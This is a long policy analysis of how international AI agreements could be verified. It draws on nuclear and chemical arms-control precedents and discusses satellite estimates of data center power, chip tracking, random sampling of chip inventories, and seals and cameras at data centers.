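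After 1991 the IAEA found that its existing agreements already allowed it to demand plans of new facilities earlier and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, and it soon began to do both. Wider access required a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each country had to accept separately. It lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice, though the host may offer an alternative if it can't provide access. More than half of the countries without nuclear weapons have accepted the protocol. An AI agreement could save years by giving inspectors broad powers at the start, even if they used only a few of them at first. The host would need firm limits on when inspectors could use the rest, since without them it would be agreeing to the final stage of inspections from the start.

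The protocol has made inspectors better at following up suspicions, but they still depend heavily on intelligence agencies for tips about where to look. They found particles of processed uranium at all three suspected sites they visited in Iran. Inspectors must also often accept uncertainty. The IAEA reported in its statement for 2021 that it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

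Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and they leave traces that inspectors can pick up with a cloth years later. Inspectors looking for hidden data centers would have no such traces to collect, because computing leaves no residue.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, attributes the IAEA's strength to comparing what a country reports with what inspectors find and what outside sources show. A false report goes undetected only if it matches both. Krawec compared 24 of the agency's tools with possible versions for AI. The paper rates a public database of news, company announcements and shipping records as highly feasible, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It rates full lists of the hardware in each data center low on feasibility, because no international body has the power to require them. This is a fair judgment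 of what a world agency could do soon, but two rivals could exchange such lists directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missiles.

### A right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention has included strong inspection rights since it took effect in 1997. Its 193 members accept routine inspections of declared sites and can't refuse a challenge inspection.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, even though Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The convention's inspectorate investigated through fact-finding missions instead, and the other members eventually suspended some of Syria's rights.

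Syria had Russia's support, which fits the view of Andersson Sundén and colleagues that a powerful protector deters accusers. The problem would be worse for AI, where the likely suspects are themselves great powers. An accuser also risks exposing its intelligence sources, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. Some governments may have obeyed the convention because they feared a challenge inspection, but nobody can tell how many because the right to request one has not been used. For the same reason, nobody knows whether managed access would work if the government managing it had something to hide.

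Under the INF Treaty, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and later 15 and then 10. Neither side had to accuse the other to make a visit, so visits carried no insult. IAEA staff can likewise request access under the Additional Protocol without one government first accusing another. An agreement on data centers could give each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits that it is expected to use up. But the INF quotas covered only declared sites. A visit to an undeclared warehouse would still look like an accusation, because the inspecting state would have no other reason to go there.

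### Do strong systems need weak ones first?

Baker's review gives the best historical support for starting small. It covers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, American and Soviet limits on missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, and it followed a weaker one. IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors at first. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites in 1972, agreed to inspections for medium-range missiles in 1987, and extended them to long-range missiles in 1991.

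The clean record is weaker evidence than it seems because it rests on so few cases. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems, and those systems detected all of them. A system that detects only half of all attempts would still have a one-in-eight chance of detecting three out of three. Governments may also have cheated without anyone finding out, though Baker points out that a state with a new nuclear weapon usually wants others to know about it. A state might, however, prefer to keep a powerful new AI model secret.

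Baker's other finding is based only on strong systems and what preceded them. But governments choosing a first step need to know how often a weak system becomes a strong one, and estimating that requires also counting the weak systems that never grew.

| Subject | First checks | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear material | Research reactors only | All declared sites, then a search for undeclared ones in countries that agree |
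| American and Soviet missiles | Satellites and other national technical means | Inspections from 1988, which Russia halted in 2022 |
| Nuclear tests | Countries' own sensors | A worldwide sensor network, but the treaty allowing inspections for all tests never took effect |
| European military exercises | None | Inspections from 1987, in a system Russia left in 2023 |
| Biological weapons | None | Still no formal inspections |
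| Chemical weapons | Routine and challenge inspections from the start | Routine inspections continue, and nobody has used a challenge |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest case of a weak verification system that was never strengthened. It relies on countries to report on themselves. The Soviet Union violated it by secretly developing biological weapons until defectors revealed the program, and even then the members did not agree on inspections. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposed method because it might expose companies' secrets, which is also the most likely objection to inspecting data centers.

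Governments can skip the weak early stage of inspections, as they did with the chemical weapons treaty. But the treaty's founders could draw on decades of nuclear inspections, and they modeled their organization on the IAEA. AI negotiators could borrow from past inspections in the same way, so they might not need to repeat every early step.

Six famous cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and they don't show that the early steps caused the later ones. Gorbachev's change of policy opened Soviet missile bases to inspection. The IAEA gained its wider powers because its weaker system had failed, and fortunately the failure came to light before Iraq had a bomb. If an AI agreement has to wait for a similar scandal, the forbidden model may already exist by then, with copies in several places.

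The early systems did give governments trained inspectors, procedures, tested equipment and some experience of hosting foreigners by the time the chance to expand arrived. Baker similarly recommends setting up a limited system that is easy to strengthen, and meanwhile developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets. This recommendation is sound even if weak systems often fail to grow, provided the first one is cheap and governments don't mistake it for real assurance.

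### Ninety-nine mechanisms

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University published an analysis of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 agreements from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time and use an international body's inspectors 5 percent of the time. Treaties with many members use an international body's inspectors 47 percent of the time. With dozens of members, mutual inspections are hard to organize, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

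For an agreement between the United States and China alone, the precedent is therefore for each country to send its own officers to monitor the other, as at Votkinsk and Magna. All ten clauses in the dataset that forbid interference with satellites and other national technical means also come from two-country treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Two AI powers could adopt such clauses early because they don't require either side to admit inspectors. They might agree, for example, not to hide a data center's cooling equipment under a false roof.

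International bodies use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of countries that inspect each other. This is weaker evidence for putting instruments before visits than it appears, because the main examples, the IAEA and the test-ban organization with its 337 monitoring facilities, had unusually suitable things to measure. Stored plutonium should stay where it is, so a camera only has to show that nothing moved. The explosions that the test-ban organization monitors send waves through the whole planet. Chips in a data center are supposed to be busy all the time, so instruments there would have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

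A dataset of signed treaties also leaves out failed negotiations, including those in which one side asked for too much access. It can show which arrangements usually go together, but not which of them made an agreement possible or whether any of them caught violations. The history of Magna alone is enough to show that a private American plant could operate for years with Soviet officers at its gate. But negotiators can't learn from missile plants, however many they study, whether a power meter can identify a training run.

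Andersson Sundén and colleagues name three ways in which AI differs from the subjects of earlier inspections. The first is dual use. Sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian purpose, but the same computing cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous and not just whether a substance is present. The difference is serious for workload checks but smaller for a rule that only limits the size of training runs. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

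Staffing is the second difference, because AI companies pay several times what inspectors earn. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits its staff to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise as a result. A partial answer is to use contractors, as the United States did at Votkinsk. Hughes Technical Services supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans there, including technicians and linguists, while a few military officers were in charge. A government could hire AI engineers on similar terms, but the host would worry about where the engineers worked next.

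The third difference is how fast the technology changes. The chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, while AI capabilities are superseded every 6 to 24 months. CargoScan took about 20 months to enter regular use at Votkinsk, and the missiles it measured did not change in that time. If an instrument took as long to install in a data center, it might have to monitor chips and training methods that its designers had never seen.

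## What can be learned about a data center without entering it

Under New START, inspectors could visit a missile base and check the host's list by counting what was there. Two governments that exchanged lists of AI data centers without allowing visits would have to check them against satellite images, public records and chip sales. From this evidence they could estimate the size of a known site fairly well, but they could estimate only poorly how many chips it holds and would learn almost nothing about what the chips are doing.

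### What to declare

A useful declaration would list each site's location, power capacity, chips, owner and users, along with any large training runs planned there. Outsiders can check some of these much better than others.

| Declared item | Outside evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Location and buildings | Satellite images, building permits | Whether a large site exists and how far construction has got |
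| Power capacity | Cooling equipment, substations, generator permits | A figure usually within a factor of 1.4 |
| Chip types and numbers | Power capacity, opening date, sales records | A wide range |
| Owner and users | Permits, company statements | Often the owner, less often the users |
| Planned training runs | Almost none | Very little |

The states would also have to agree on what counts as one site. Under Epoch AI's 10-kilometer rule of thumb, a host could build two halls 15 kilometers apart and declare two medium-sized sites, so listing every building would be safer.

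Yearly updates could miss a lot of growth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company statements to track a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 to 81,000 in August, as two more buildings opened.

A government that relied on its companies' announcements could also unintentionally submit a false list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the announcements for a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with pictures of the site. The builder, Khazna, reported on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from 18 days earlier shows bare ground where part of the foundation should have been. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the frame seems to have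 neared completion only around August.

### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a site's power from above. Analysts look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that warehouses and factories seldom have. They identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and fans, and sometimes measure the fans. Epoch AI's statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, uses these observations to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. The analysts then use that figure to estimate IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment alone.

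Analysts can check the model's estimates against permits. On one building at Google's Omaha site, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. From these, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. American data centers also usually need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications may include blueprints. But companies change their plans, and many governments don't publish such documents.

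Epoch AI estimates that its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Product specifications leave room for errors of up to a factor of two. The model's results have been between 77 and 118 percent of the available reference values, but Epoch AI adjusted the model partly to fit those values, so it may be less accurate for unfamiliar sites. Misidentifying equipment can make an estimate badly wrong. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

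Going from power to chips adds more uncertainty. Suppose the cooling equipment at a site suggests 100 megawatts of IT power.

1. With an error of up to a factor of 1.4 either way, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 megawatts.

2. Some of this power goes to equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI allows for it by dividing by 1.14, which leaves between 63 and 123 megawatts for the servers.

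3. The power per chip depends on the type. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 per chip. A rack of 72 newer B200 chips draws about 132 kilowatts, or 1.83 per chip.

4. The site could therefore hold between 49,000 and 96,000 H100s, or between 34,000 and 67,000 B200s.

5. A B200 can do about 2.5 times as many calculations a second as an H100. In computing capacity, the site could be anywhere from 49,000 to 167,000 H100-equivalents.

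These figures assume full racks. For buildings at Horinger, Epoch AI uses a reported occupancy of about 76 percent. At that rate, the lowest count here would fall from 34,000 chips to 26,000.

A host with 80,000 H100s at this site could declare 60,000, and outside observers would see nothing to contradict it. The undeclared 20,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁵ calculations in about two weeks, on the assumptions used earlier for Omaha.

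Knowing the chip type would narrow the range a good deal. By Epoch AI's estimates, Omaha has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Horinger about 480. But at most sites, Epoch AI has to infer the type from the chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. That inference is sensible for a company with nothing to hide, but it could badly underestimate the computing power of a site full of smuggled chips.

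### Running, but doing what?

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was difficult to determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from such images. Epoch AI's later work partly answers the objection about power, since an estimate within a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a large site from a medium one. But cooling equipment only shows how much power a site could use, which may be more than it is using. The objection about chips still holds, as the range above shows.

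The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images can't show the chips, but considers them valuable for checking anything outdoors. The AI company xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at the Colossus data center in Memphis, but photographs taken from a chartered airplane in April 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Pictures taken during construction can also show a hall's floor layout, and so roughly how many rows of racks will fit.

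Outsiders can often tell whether a building is in use. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored smudges in the picture. Epoch AI looked for these smudges at Horinger, along with water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked in front.

Thermal cameras may do this better. SatVu, a British company, launched a satellite in March 2026 that can photograph heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters. It told DataCentreNews UK that such images can show which parts of a facility are running and which substations and cooling systems are under load. SatVu sells the images, so its claim is partly advertising. The method's main weakness is that different kinds of computing give off similar heat. A bitcoin mine, like the one in an earlier SatVu image discussed in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, turns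 electricity into heat around the clock, much as an AI data center does. A hall that is training a model also gives off heat like one that is answering customers' questions. Meters inside the site might distinguish training from inference, but installing them requires access.

Even the identity of a data center's user can be secret. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI often can't find out who uses a particular building or how much of it they use. An inspecting state might know who owns a site, and know its power to within 40 percent, without knowing whose model is being trained there.

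Governments without their own satellites also depend on companies that can stop selling them images. The Space Review reports that commercial operators, under pressure from the US government, stopped selling images of the region during the conflict between the United States and Iran. This would be a problem for smaller members of a wider agreement, though it matters little to China or the United States, which have their own satellites.

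### Searching for undeclared sites

Finding a site that the host left off its declaration is much harder than checking a declared one, because the analyst doesn't know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to this search. Baker and colleagues would add infrared images, social media posts and the records of companies that supply data center equipment, followed by inspections of suspicious sites. They expect a site that is underwater or otherwise well hidden to be hard to find even with these methods, if the people involved keep it secret.

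Secrecy is difficult at the largest sites because they need so many people. Stargate's site at Abilene needs a few thousand construction workers. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding insiders who report violations, as the US securities regulator does by paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties. Because a determined government could stop its employees from making contact, Wasil and colleagues also propose regular interviews with staff, which the host would have to allow.

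In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how detection gets harder as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 has chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. They conclude that most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. If a government is trying to hide them, they can't rule out undetected sites with between 10,000 and 100,000, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

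These are judgments, not measured probabilities. The 10,000 figure relies on a single open study, in which a computer program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. A search program must also avoid flagging buildings that are not data centers. If a country had 100,000 industrial buildings of roughly the right size and the program wrongly flagged 1 percent, analysts would have 1,000 false leads.

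Electricity records can narrow the search if the utilities cooperate. A data center's demand is high and steady, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But bitcoin mines, telephone exchanges and some factories also run day and night. American officials have identified 137 bitcoin mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

### Following the chips

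In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips over searching for buildings. They think a government that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and hundreds of existing data centers have more capacity than that. Inspectors searching for buildings would also waste much of their effort, since more than 80 percent of the electricity that data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI.

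Chip production is easier to watch because so few companies can do it. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Monitors would record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared site. If the host country's declared sites held fewer chips than it had received, it would have to explain the difference.

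Chips sold before tracking began are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in giant data centers and customer records would lead to the others. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that substantial uncertainty remains and that the group's members had different intuitions about secret projects.

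Even accounting for 98.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips would leave about 300,000 missing. If one government had them all and they were H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁵ calculations in about a day. How much this matters depends on the agreement. A secret project with 300,000 chips might not catch up with lawful projects that had millions, but it would easily break a ban on all runs of 10²⁵ calculations.

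Sales records can also be wrong about where chips end up. American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through an intermediary to China, according to Epoch AI. At the price Scher and colleagues give for small clusters, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported. It is encouraging that investigators found these discrepancies, but the suspects were companies, and a government that broke an agreement would control its own customs records.

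Tracking would also have to cover chips that a rival makes for itself. Horinger uses Ascend chips designed by Huawei, and foreign sales records would not include any made in Chinese factories. The inspecting state would need monitors in those factories, which the host might find as hard to accept as inspectors in its data centers. Scher and Thiergart recommend watching data center construction as well as chips, and Iraq's undeclared nuclear program is a good reason not to rely on a single list.

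### Twenty sites instead of one

A developer can also divide a training run among several data centers. Google trained Gemini Ultra across more than one, using fast network links. Newer methods exchange results less often, so slower links are enough. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a government that divides a run needing 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, with 5,000 at each. They think it would gladly pay 30 percent more to avoid detection. Even if the division made the work 30 percent slower, the sites could reach 10²⁵ calculations in less than four days.

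An agreement that covered only sites with more than 10,000 chips would miss all 20. States could instead limit the total calculations in a run, wherever the chips are. That would close the legal loophole, but inspectors would still have to know about the small sites. Lowering the size at which a site must be declared would make the list much longer. According to a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. Most of these have no AI chips, but someone would have to verify that.

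MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that several detection methods together would make it highly unlikely that such an operation stayed secret. More sites create more chances for a mistake. If each of 20 sites independently had a 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one was discovered would be 64 percent. At 1 percent each, it would be 18 percent. In practice the chances would be linked, because a disguise that worked at one site would probably work at the rest, and a single defector from the team in charge could expose them all.

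The strength of MIRI's argument therefore depends on how many chips are unaccounted for. A government would struggle to equip 20 secret sites if chip records were good, but it could find enough chips if a million had no known owner.

### A list of targets

A host has reason to fear that its rival would use the list to plan an attack. But much of the information about the largest sites is already public, so declaring the address of a campus like Abilene adds almost no risk. In September 2026 Epoch AI's public database had 86 sites, with satellite images. By December Epoch estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 percent. Intelligence agencies presumably know about more sites.

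Scher and Thiergart warn that a requirement to declare every data center above 5 megawatts could cover those that run a government's classified networks. Limiting the list to sites with AI chips would exclude many of these, and information about the rest could be protected by holding it in escrow. The host could also omit details that would help an attacker but that an inspector would not need at this stage, such as the route of the power cables.

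Disclosing chip counts can embarrass a government as well as help its enemies. Epoch AI already estimates that Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. With an official count, Washington would know whether the gap was wider or narrower than it looked. A government that was behind might prefer to keep its rival uncertain, as the British Admiralty did between the wars.

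An attacker could use plans for training runs to choose when to strike, and competitors could use them to estimate when to expect a new model. The plans are also the hardest part of the declaration for outsiders to check. They would be useful mainly later, once inspectors could examine job records. A large run missing from the declaration would then itself be a violation, and the host could not easily claim that it had forgotten to mention it.

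If the United States and China exchanged complete lists of their data centers, China would reveal more new information. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, where companies publicize their projects and many local governments put permits online. China might therefore reasonably ask for something in return. For example, the United States could give chip counts for its largest campuses from the start, while China at first gave only locations and power capacity.

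## What inspectors could see and count inside

In the earlier example of a site with 100 megawatts of computing power, satellite images and public records could only narrow the number of chips to between 34,000 and 96,000. Visitors could narrow that range further in an afternoon and, with more time, check individual chips. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed them. Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. But no international body has yet reported results from inspecting AI data centers, so for now the case for inspections depends mostly on engineering and arithmetic. Baker and colleagues were still calling for pilot programs in 2025.

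### A tour of the site

An escorted visit might start outdoors at the substation, where inspectors could read each transformer's maximum load on its plate. In the cooling plant, they would see large pipes carrying warm water from the halls and cool water back. By this point they would have learned little that satellites couldn't show, but they could be sure that the equipment is real and that something inside is producing heat.

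Visitors learn more in the data halls. If the site in the example used racks of 72 chips, it would have about 660 racks. The terms of the visit forbid counting, but visitors could hardly avoid noticing 12 rows of about 55 racks each. Racks of different generations also look different, so an expert could probably tell which chips they hold. Together, these observations would suggest about 48,000 chips. Thick bundles of optical fiber above the racks would show that the chips can work together on one job.

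The estimate could still be wrong, because a closed rack may be half empty or hold broken or fake equipment. Heat is also weak evidence of working servers, because engineers test new halls with electric heaters that draw as much power as servers.

Visitors would learn nothing reliable about what the chips are running or have run in the past. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, where inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. If the guide says that the chips in a hall run a chatbot, visitors will see nothing in the room that could disprove it, and the host chooses what the control room screens show.

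A tour is therefore best at exposing large lies, such as declaring a warehouse to be a data center. Visitors with a floor plan could also notice a room that the tour skipped. The IAEA checks the layout of nuclear plants on site during construction to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centers, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips. An early visit also burdens the host less, because the building doesn't yet contain any chips or data.

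### Checking chips against the list

An inventory inspection compares the chips in the building with the host's declaration. The steps below combine suggestions from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Baker and others.

1. Before the visit, the host sends a list of every chip's serial number and rack position, a floor plan, delivery records and the names of the escorts.

2. After arriving, the inspectors draw a random sample from the list. If they drew it earlier, the host could borrow missing chips from another site.

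3. At each selected position, a technician opens the server and the inspectors read the serial number from the label on the chip's circuit board. They also look for signs that someone has moved the label.

4. The inspectors check that the chip works and is genuine. The technician disconnects the server from the network, so that no other machine can answer for it, and the inspectors send the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the inspectors check the signature against the manufacturer's records.

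5. The inspectors draw a second sample from the floor plan and read the serial numbers of whatever chips they find there.

6. Other inspectors watch the exits, so that nobody can move chips into a room that the team has already checked.

7. The team photographs the equipment, seals what it can and reports any differences.

The second sample matters because checking the list can reveal missing chips but not extra ones. Suppose a host has 80,000 chips and declares 60,000. Every chip on the list is in place, so the first sample finds nothing wrong. But a quarter of the chips on the floor aren't on the list, so inspectors who checked 11 chips from the floor at random would find at least one unlisted chip 96 percent of the time. This works only if the extra chips are in rooms inspectors can enter.

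The Supermicro smuggling case shows why reading labels isn't enough. Prosecutors say in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that the defendants filled rented warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, nonworking replicas meant to fool Supermicro's own auditors. Before a visit by the US Department of Commerce, two men allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the dummies. Security cameras recorded them. One of the two men, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

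The dummies stood in a warehouse and couldn't have answered an electronic challenge. A government could attempt a better fake by extracting the secret key from a real chip. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main weakness of such checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level, which is meant to withstand active deception, includes short-notice visits and destroying some chips to examine them. The scale's creators say this level isn't yet feasible.

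### How many chips to check

If a share m of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Suppose a host declares 100,000 chips, 1 percent are missing, and inspectors check 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1 percent are missing, the same sample size gives them just a 26 percent chance.

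| Missing chips out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1 percent) | 95 percent | About 300 |
| 100 (0.1 percent) | 26 percent | About 2,950 |
| 10 (0.01 percent) | 3 percent | About 25,900 |

A gap of 100 chips at one site isn't very alarming. On the assumptions used earlier for Omaha, a training run of 10²⁵ calculations would take 100 H100s almost eight years, and 1,000 H100s about 290 days. The danger is that small gaps at many sites could add up. If 200 sites each lacked 100 chips, the host would have 20,000 to use elsewhere. But inspectors who checked 300 chips at every site could expect to find gaps at about 50 of the 200.

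To get the full benefit of 300 checks, inspectors have to open 300 different servers. Checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers would save time and give a sample of 304, but a host that wants to move chips would probably take whole servers. The 38 servers would then amount to only 38 independent checks, with a 32 percent chance of finding a gap when 1 percent of servers are missing.

Even honest hosts would fail some of these checks, because chips break and are replaced between updates to the host's list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45 percent were replaced each year because of failures. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. If the host updated its list every 90 days, about 110 entries would be wrong by the end of each period, and 300 checks at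 that point would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The host should therefore record every replacement on the day it happens, and the agreement should set a limit on mismatches.

### Finding a training run by sampling

A chip that is in the right place may still have taken part in a forbidden training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to detect this by sampling chips, too. Software built into each chip would save a coded fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days. An inspector would check the chip's serial number, read its log and look for physical damage. Shavit argues that disabling the log would usually damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

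Inspectors would need to find only one chip with an incriminating log. For a host with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that checking 771 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ calculations within 30 days of its end. A smaller run leaves evidence on fewer chips, so catching one the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model that took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, would require about 24,300 checks a year.

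Logs would also make it harder to hide a short run between visits. In a 35-hour run on every chip at a large site, about 14 percent of the chips would save a fingerprint. If the logs were intact, inspectors who arrived months later and checked 16 chips at random would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one fingerprint.

However, the chips don't have this feature. Harack and colleagues call it speculative and mostly set Shavit's scheme aside for that reason. Without the logs, the same sample would show only that the host still had its chips.

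### Staff and cost

Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four each working day. At that rate, a team of ten would take about eight working days to check 300 chips. This is comparable to the IAEA's yearly inventory of a large nuclear plant, which Baker says can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks. Checking 100,000 chips this way would take one inspector 100 years. Reading labels would be much faster, and a team could save the full examination for a sample, but it would risk missing good fakes.

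Harack and colleagues likewise consider it infeasible to inspect every chip often. They would have inspectors check all of a site's hardware once, then return to examine small parts of it after repairs, after a challenge or at random.

For a worldwide system, Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year to catch a run of 10²⁵ calculations anywhere. This would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. With 20 million such chips, the number of inspectors would double.

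Baker's formula gives a much lower figure. If a violation requires 10,000 chips for a year, and the world has the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted, inspectors need to check only about 4,650 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of finding one of the 10,000. The figures differ mainly because Shavit's inspectors are trying to catch a smaller, shorter violation, which could use about 1,300 chips for a month, and they would have to catch it within another month.

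Baker also assumes that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day, since many chips work on the same job. Inspecting 300 chips at a site with 100,000 would then interrupt as much computing as shutting down the whole site for about seven hours. Baker concludes that inspections would cost less than the IAEA's nuclear inspections or roughly the same, counting anything up to ten times as much as roughly the same.

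Inspecting each of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's public database four times a year, with 300 checks per visit, would require about 103 inspectors. If they earned the same as nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, their salaries would total $8 million to $13 million a year. Travel and equipment would add to that, but the salary bill is tiny compared with the cost of building one large site. Finding enough qualified inspectors and persuading hosts to let them in would probably be harder than paying them.

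### Seals, cameras and repairs

Inspectors need a way to keep their count valid after they leave. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter as a cheap way to mark a chip. It dries in a random pattern that inspectors can photograph and compare later. The same adhesive across a rack door would make a good seal.

A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 would need almost 1,400 seals. The IAEA uses about 23,000 seals and more than 1,400 cameras worldwide, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. Data center staff open racks much more often than nuclear workers open stored fuel. Replacing 450 chips a year would break the seals on more than a quarter of the racks, and technicians also have to fix cables, memory and pumps. Seals therefore suit spare chips and switched-off halls better than working racks.

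Cameras are more practical for working halls. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install their own cameras and aim them at the chips, to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies chips. They also think the two states could jointly monitor the entrances within two years, using the fences and cameras that most sites already have. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone tampering with one appears on the other. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, it also suggests adding laser scanners that detect movement across a boundary, so that a cheat would have to fake both records consistently.

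Repairs need their own rules, because a host could otherwise report working chips as broken and take them elsewhere. A technician could remove a failed chip in view of a camera, record its number and the replacement's, and lock it in a sealed cage until the next inspection. A country with 10 million chips and the replacement rate above would discard 45,000 a year. If a tenth of them still worked, the country could equip a hidden site with 4,500. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction of old chips, or that the host store them until they are obsolete. A rule could also require sites to keep each new chip for a minimum period, so that an operator couldn't always claim that the chip inspectors want to see has just left.

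A host that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data halls could bring chips to the inspectors instead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the US government ask foreign buyers to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Rival states could use a neutral site, and Shavit points out that the host could first remove the server's storage drives. Delivering the chips on time would be good evidence that the host hadn't sold them abroad. It wouldn't prove that the chips had been where the host said, because a truck could bring them from a secret site in the same country within 48 hours.

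### What a visitor could take away

Harack and colleagues think it "exceedingly unlikely" that an inspector using only human senses would learn anything highly sensitive in a data center. The inspector would see the building's layout, the hardware and how it is connected, all of which the host has agreed to show. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at missile sites, where they had more to hide.

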